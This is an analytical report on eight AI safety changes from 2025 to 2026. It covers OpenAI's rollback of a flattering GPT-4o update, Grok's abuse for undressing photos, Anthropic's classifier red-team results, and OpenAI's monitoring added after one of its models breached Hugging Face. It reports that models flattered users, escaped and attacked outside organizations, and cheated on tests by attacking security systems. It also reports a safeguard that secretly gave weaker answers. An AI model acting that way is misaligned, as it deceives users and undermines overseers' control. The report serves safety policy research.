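None of these fixes reaches copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, a commentator named Roetzer told Marketing AI Institute that nobody could have rolled back the same update to an open-source model.

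### Eight changes and their triggers

In the table below, "incident" means a visible failure or a public outcry, and "company policy" means work that the developer's own rules or plans called for. The last column shows whether the change also reached models already on sale.

| Date | Trigger | Change | Measured effect | Cost | Did older models gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 | Company policy, cheaper technology | Anthropic rebuilds its weapons filters | Testers find fewer serious weaknesses per attempt | Computing cost falls by over 90%; 0.05% of traffic refused | Yes, at least Sonnet 4.5 |
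| April 2025 | Incident | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update | No figure given | Loses the update's other improvements | The fix was the older version |
| January 2026 | Incident, regulator | xAI limits Grok's image editing | No matching count afterwards | Free users lose image tools | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Incident | Anthropic makes a hidden Fable 5 safeguard visible | No figure given | May be easier to probe | No |
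| August 2026 | Company policy | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter | About 85% fewer blocked biology requests | Change in missed harmful requests unknown | No |
| August 2026 | Incident, company policy | OpenAI pauses some training and expands monitoring | No figure for released models | About 20% of the computing power monitored, plus delays | Mainly covers models in development |
| August to October 2026 | Lawsuit, incident | OpenAI adds protections for teenagers | Outside test finds failures in five areas before the latest changes | Some adults must prove their age | Unclear |
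| September 2026 | Company policy, incident | OpenAI strengthens Astra's cyber safeguards | Refuses 91.5% of test attacks, against 59% for an earlier model | Interrupts some legitimate work | No upgrade announced |

The US government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which led Anthropic to add a new cyber filter. This would be a ninth case, in which a regulator prompted the change.

### The update that flattered users

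On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported users' delusions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

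By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours.

The flattery came partly from a change in how OpenAI trained the model. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

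Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.95. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if users' ratings count for 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.74.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

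This was accidental backsliding, and the rollback only returned users to the version they had a week earlier. Any lasting improvement had to come from the changes OpenAI promised to its review process. It said it would test for flattery before release and block a launch over bad behavior even if it couldn't measure that behavior precisely. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so an approval that covers only the original model would soon provide little evidence about the one people are using.

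### Grok's image editing

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The researcher Genevieve Oh, cited by The Decoder, estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or revealing images an hour before the company acted.

xAI first limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. The law firm Crowell & Moring quotes critics who called this "monetizing abuse". Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. Two days later, X, the social network that offers Grok, announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to DW, this limit covered all users, but X blocked the creation of new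 images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal.

The limits reportedly didn't cover the Grok assistant inside X, and on January 15 people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Washington Times (2026) also noted reports that the editing limit wasn't working yet.

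X acted quickly once a regulator that could impose large fines got involved, but victims, politicians and the press were also pressing it. It is harder to judge how much X's limit reduced the number of images. Even a limit that stopped 99% of them would have left about 1,600 a day at the earlier rate, and someone would have had to repeat Oh's count with the same method a few weeks later to learn how many remained.

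### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, while it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). In early October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the product and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). Three days later, the Los Angeles Times covered a report that the alerts meant to warn parents had not worked (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026).

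OpenAI announced further changes on October 30. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes the main ones:

- ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question seems harmless.
- It will give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out.
- It will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.
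- OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages now keeps checking new signals and can move an account to the teen version later.

An adult the system mistakes for a teenager can confirm their age through an outside company. A historian asking about an old attack will get a vaguer answer, even though the details may be easy to find elsewhere. Ending a chat could also cut off someone who would have accepted help, so OpenAI should check what users do after it ends their chats.

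The lawsuits probably contributed, since a new wave was filed that month. But the failed outside test came three weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI may have been working on some of the changes for much longer. The public timeline isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

OpenAI also said it had referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter. That number could rise next quarter because more users are planning violence, because the company has become better at spotting them, or because it has started referring cases on weaker evidence. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be more useful if it included how many referrals were justified and how many dangerous users the system missed.

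### Filters that became cheaper

Anthropic's weapons filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, have the best public measurements of any safeguard in the table. The first version, which appeared in January 2025, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

That version checked a user's request and the model's answer separately. Anthropic's testers found that attackers could disguise the two so that each looked harmless by itself. The company's next design checked the request and answer together, which made it harder to fool but more expensive.

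Anthropic then reduced the computation that filtering required in two steps. It first put a small filter in front of the large one, so that only suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total, reached the large filter. Later it replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. Because the model produces that activity anyway, the probe takes almost no extra computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the large filter, and the system then combined the two scores.

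Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
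| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the separate filters still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final design would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because both the models and the filters had changed in the meantime.

The evidence that the filters became harder to beat is weaker than the evidence that they became cheaper. Testers found one serious weakness in the final design in 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, they would have been expected to find about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which is better evidence of progress. However, the questions, the rewards for testers and the models behind the filters also changed between rounds. Expert attackers outside the reward program still beat the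 third design, though it took them a lot of work and automated tools.

The last step also raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% of traffic, or from 360,000 to 500,000 per billion requests. Some of those refusals will be correct, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many.

Anthropic's own policy required strong weapons filters, and its testers found the flaw, so nobody outside the company had to force the work. But the first version was expensive to run and refused many requests, which limited where the company could use it. Once a filter costs almost nothing to run, a developer has much less reason to leave it off an older or cheaper model. Anthropic ran the final design on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5, which it had released months earlier, so in this case an existing model benefited.

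### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, OpenAI made larger and more expensive changes, but they mainly concerned models in development. It made them because one of its models had breached Hugging Face in July and because a different model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, a possibility the company announced on August 7.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume only once that work met new isolation rules. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28. The changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research",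 according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had been monitoring some of its research before the incident, but not the model that escaped. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do.

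The new monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). If a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

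The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it takes less than a fifth of OpenAI's total. If the monitored work took up 30% of the company's computing power, for example, monitoring it would take another 6%.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training, even though its models had also attacked outside organizations. OpenAI's expensive response evidently didn't oblige its closest rival to copy it.

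Some of the work carried over to a product. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra was nearly ready for release, it said customers would get similar monitoring, which can stop the model mid-task. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

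These improvements are large, but they are differences between two models. OpenAI announced no matching upgrade for people who kept using Sol, although filters outside the model may have protected them too. Based on tests after the incident, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would already have prevented the breach. If that is right, the weakness was mostly in its research systems, and it makes sense that most of the repairs were made to those systems.

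Astra's safeguards can slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It acknowledged that this would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

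### Safeguards that changed in the other direction

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. It chose such a broad filter so that people with other questions could use Fable while its engineers worked on a more precise one. On August 7 it introduced a narrower filter, after rewriting the rules with advice from inside and outside experts and retraining the filter on them. In tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

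People asking about lab results or symptoms clearly benefited. It is unclear whether the risk rose, because Anthropic says only that the new filter still "generally" catches harmful and borderline requests.

Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The old filter blocks 900,000 requests, including 999 of the harmful ones. The new filter blocks 135,000, which is 85% fewer, but that figure doesn't show whether the new filter is as safe. If it still catches 999 harmful requests, Anthropic has removed a nuisance without reducing safety. If it catches 990, ten harmful requests get through instead of one.

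This also tests Anthropic's promise to keep its weapons safeguards at least as robust over time. Removing a safety margin around harmless questions is consistent with that promise as long as the filter still catches the dangerous ones, but to check this, outsiders need to know how many dangerous questions it missed before and after the change. The model that answers blocked requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less capable than Fable in biology, but a better substitute still gives more help to anyone whose request the filter has blocked, so each replacement should be tested.

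Another Fable 5 safeguard caused trouble because it was secret. When the model detected an attempt to use it to develop frontier language models, it gave a less effective answer without telling the user. The programmer Willison found the policy "tucked away" in a technical document and described a huge outcry. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. That is itself a safety problem, because an outside tester might record a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do.

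Anthropic apologized within days of the launch and began sending those requests visibly to Opus 4.8. Users can probe a visible safeguard more easily, and it may block more legitimate requests while Anthropic improves it (WinBuzzer, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports early figures from Anthropic showing that Fable's filters sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for programmers or biologists.

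### How far the pattern can be trusted

Incidents played a part in six of the eight cases. That probably overstates their importance, because routine improvements rarely make the news. Suppose a developer makes 100 safety changes in a year, 80 routine and 20 prompted by incidents. If the public hears about 5% of the routine changes and 90% of the others, it learns of four routine changes and 18 prompted by incidents. Incidents would then seem to cause 82% of the changes, although they caused 20%.

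The triggers also tend to occur together. The Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra came within weeks of each other, and either might have been enough to make OpenAI slow down. An incident can also have an effect indirectly, by prompting a regulator to step in or someone to hire a lawyer. For Grok, public anger and the threat of a fine seem to have worked together.

Rivals may influence one another through published techniques, though a rival isn't the main trigger in any of the cases. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI was already using a filter that needed little compute to decide which conversations should get a more compute-intensive check. Anthropic published its design, which used a probe, in January 2026, and by August OpenAI's research monitoring also began with detectors that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic began setting up a round-the-clock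 team for jailbreak reports in the summer, and OpenAI described its own 24-hour response program in September. The companies may have copied each other, or reached the same solutions because they had the same problem and the same government watching them.

New model launches also seem to be an important trigger for safety improvements. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards "with each successive launch" since February 2026. A launch has a deadline, a budget and an approval threshold, which a model that has been on sale for six months usually lacks. An approval threshold for the next model may therefore improve safety more than any rule about the current one, provided that customers move to the new model or the developer applies its safeguards to the old one. Safeguards don't carry over to older models automatically, as with the better refusal training in Astra.

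None of these changes has been shown to make people safer. No one has published a comparison of harm before and after the protections for teenagers or the limits on Grok, and Anthropic's figures for its weapons filters come from paid testers rather than real attackers. Some people will also have moved to other products. If half of those who lost Grok's editing tool found another one, the total number of images would fall by only half as much as the number made with Grok.

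### Records that would give a firmer answer

A dated log of every safeguard change would help most with finding what caused each one. For each change, the developer would record when it first learned of the weakness, when it approved the work and when the fix reached users. Suppose OpenAI's log showed that its engineers had approved the October limits in June. The outside test in October might have brought the release date forward, but it couldn't have prompted the limits, as people would naturally assume without the June entry.

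The log should include changes that weaken a safeguard and proposals that the developer rejected. If a company repeatedly rejects a cheap fix and then adopts it a week after somebody sues, that is good evidence that liability prompted the fix. If it makes most fixes before anyone complains, that would support people who trust developers' own commitments. Some of this information may become public in court, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, but only for failures that led to lawsuits.

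Regular tests of released models would measure the effect of each change better if the developer also ran them just before and after it. The developer should report the computation used alongside the misses and wrongful refusals, because it is easy to improve one of the three by making another worse.

A developer could also give a safeguard of uncertain value to a randomly chosen half of its accounts two weeks before the rest. If reviewers then confirmed 40 cases of misuse in the protected half and 100 in the other, the safeguard probably prevented about 60% of such cases in the protected half. A developer shouldn't do this with a fix for a known and serious danger, because that would leave half its users exposed. It could still learn something about such a fix by comparing places or products that received it on different dates. X blocked some Grok images only where they are illegal, which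 would have allowed such a comparison if anyone had counted images by country.

Outsiders would have to check the log, and some already have the access to do so. METR's staff inside Anthropic and the assessors working with OpenAI could compare a sample of entries with the companies' internal records. They could also list every model still on sale and note which ones didn't get a new safeguard.
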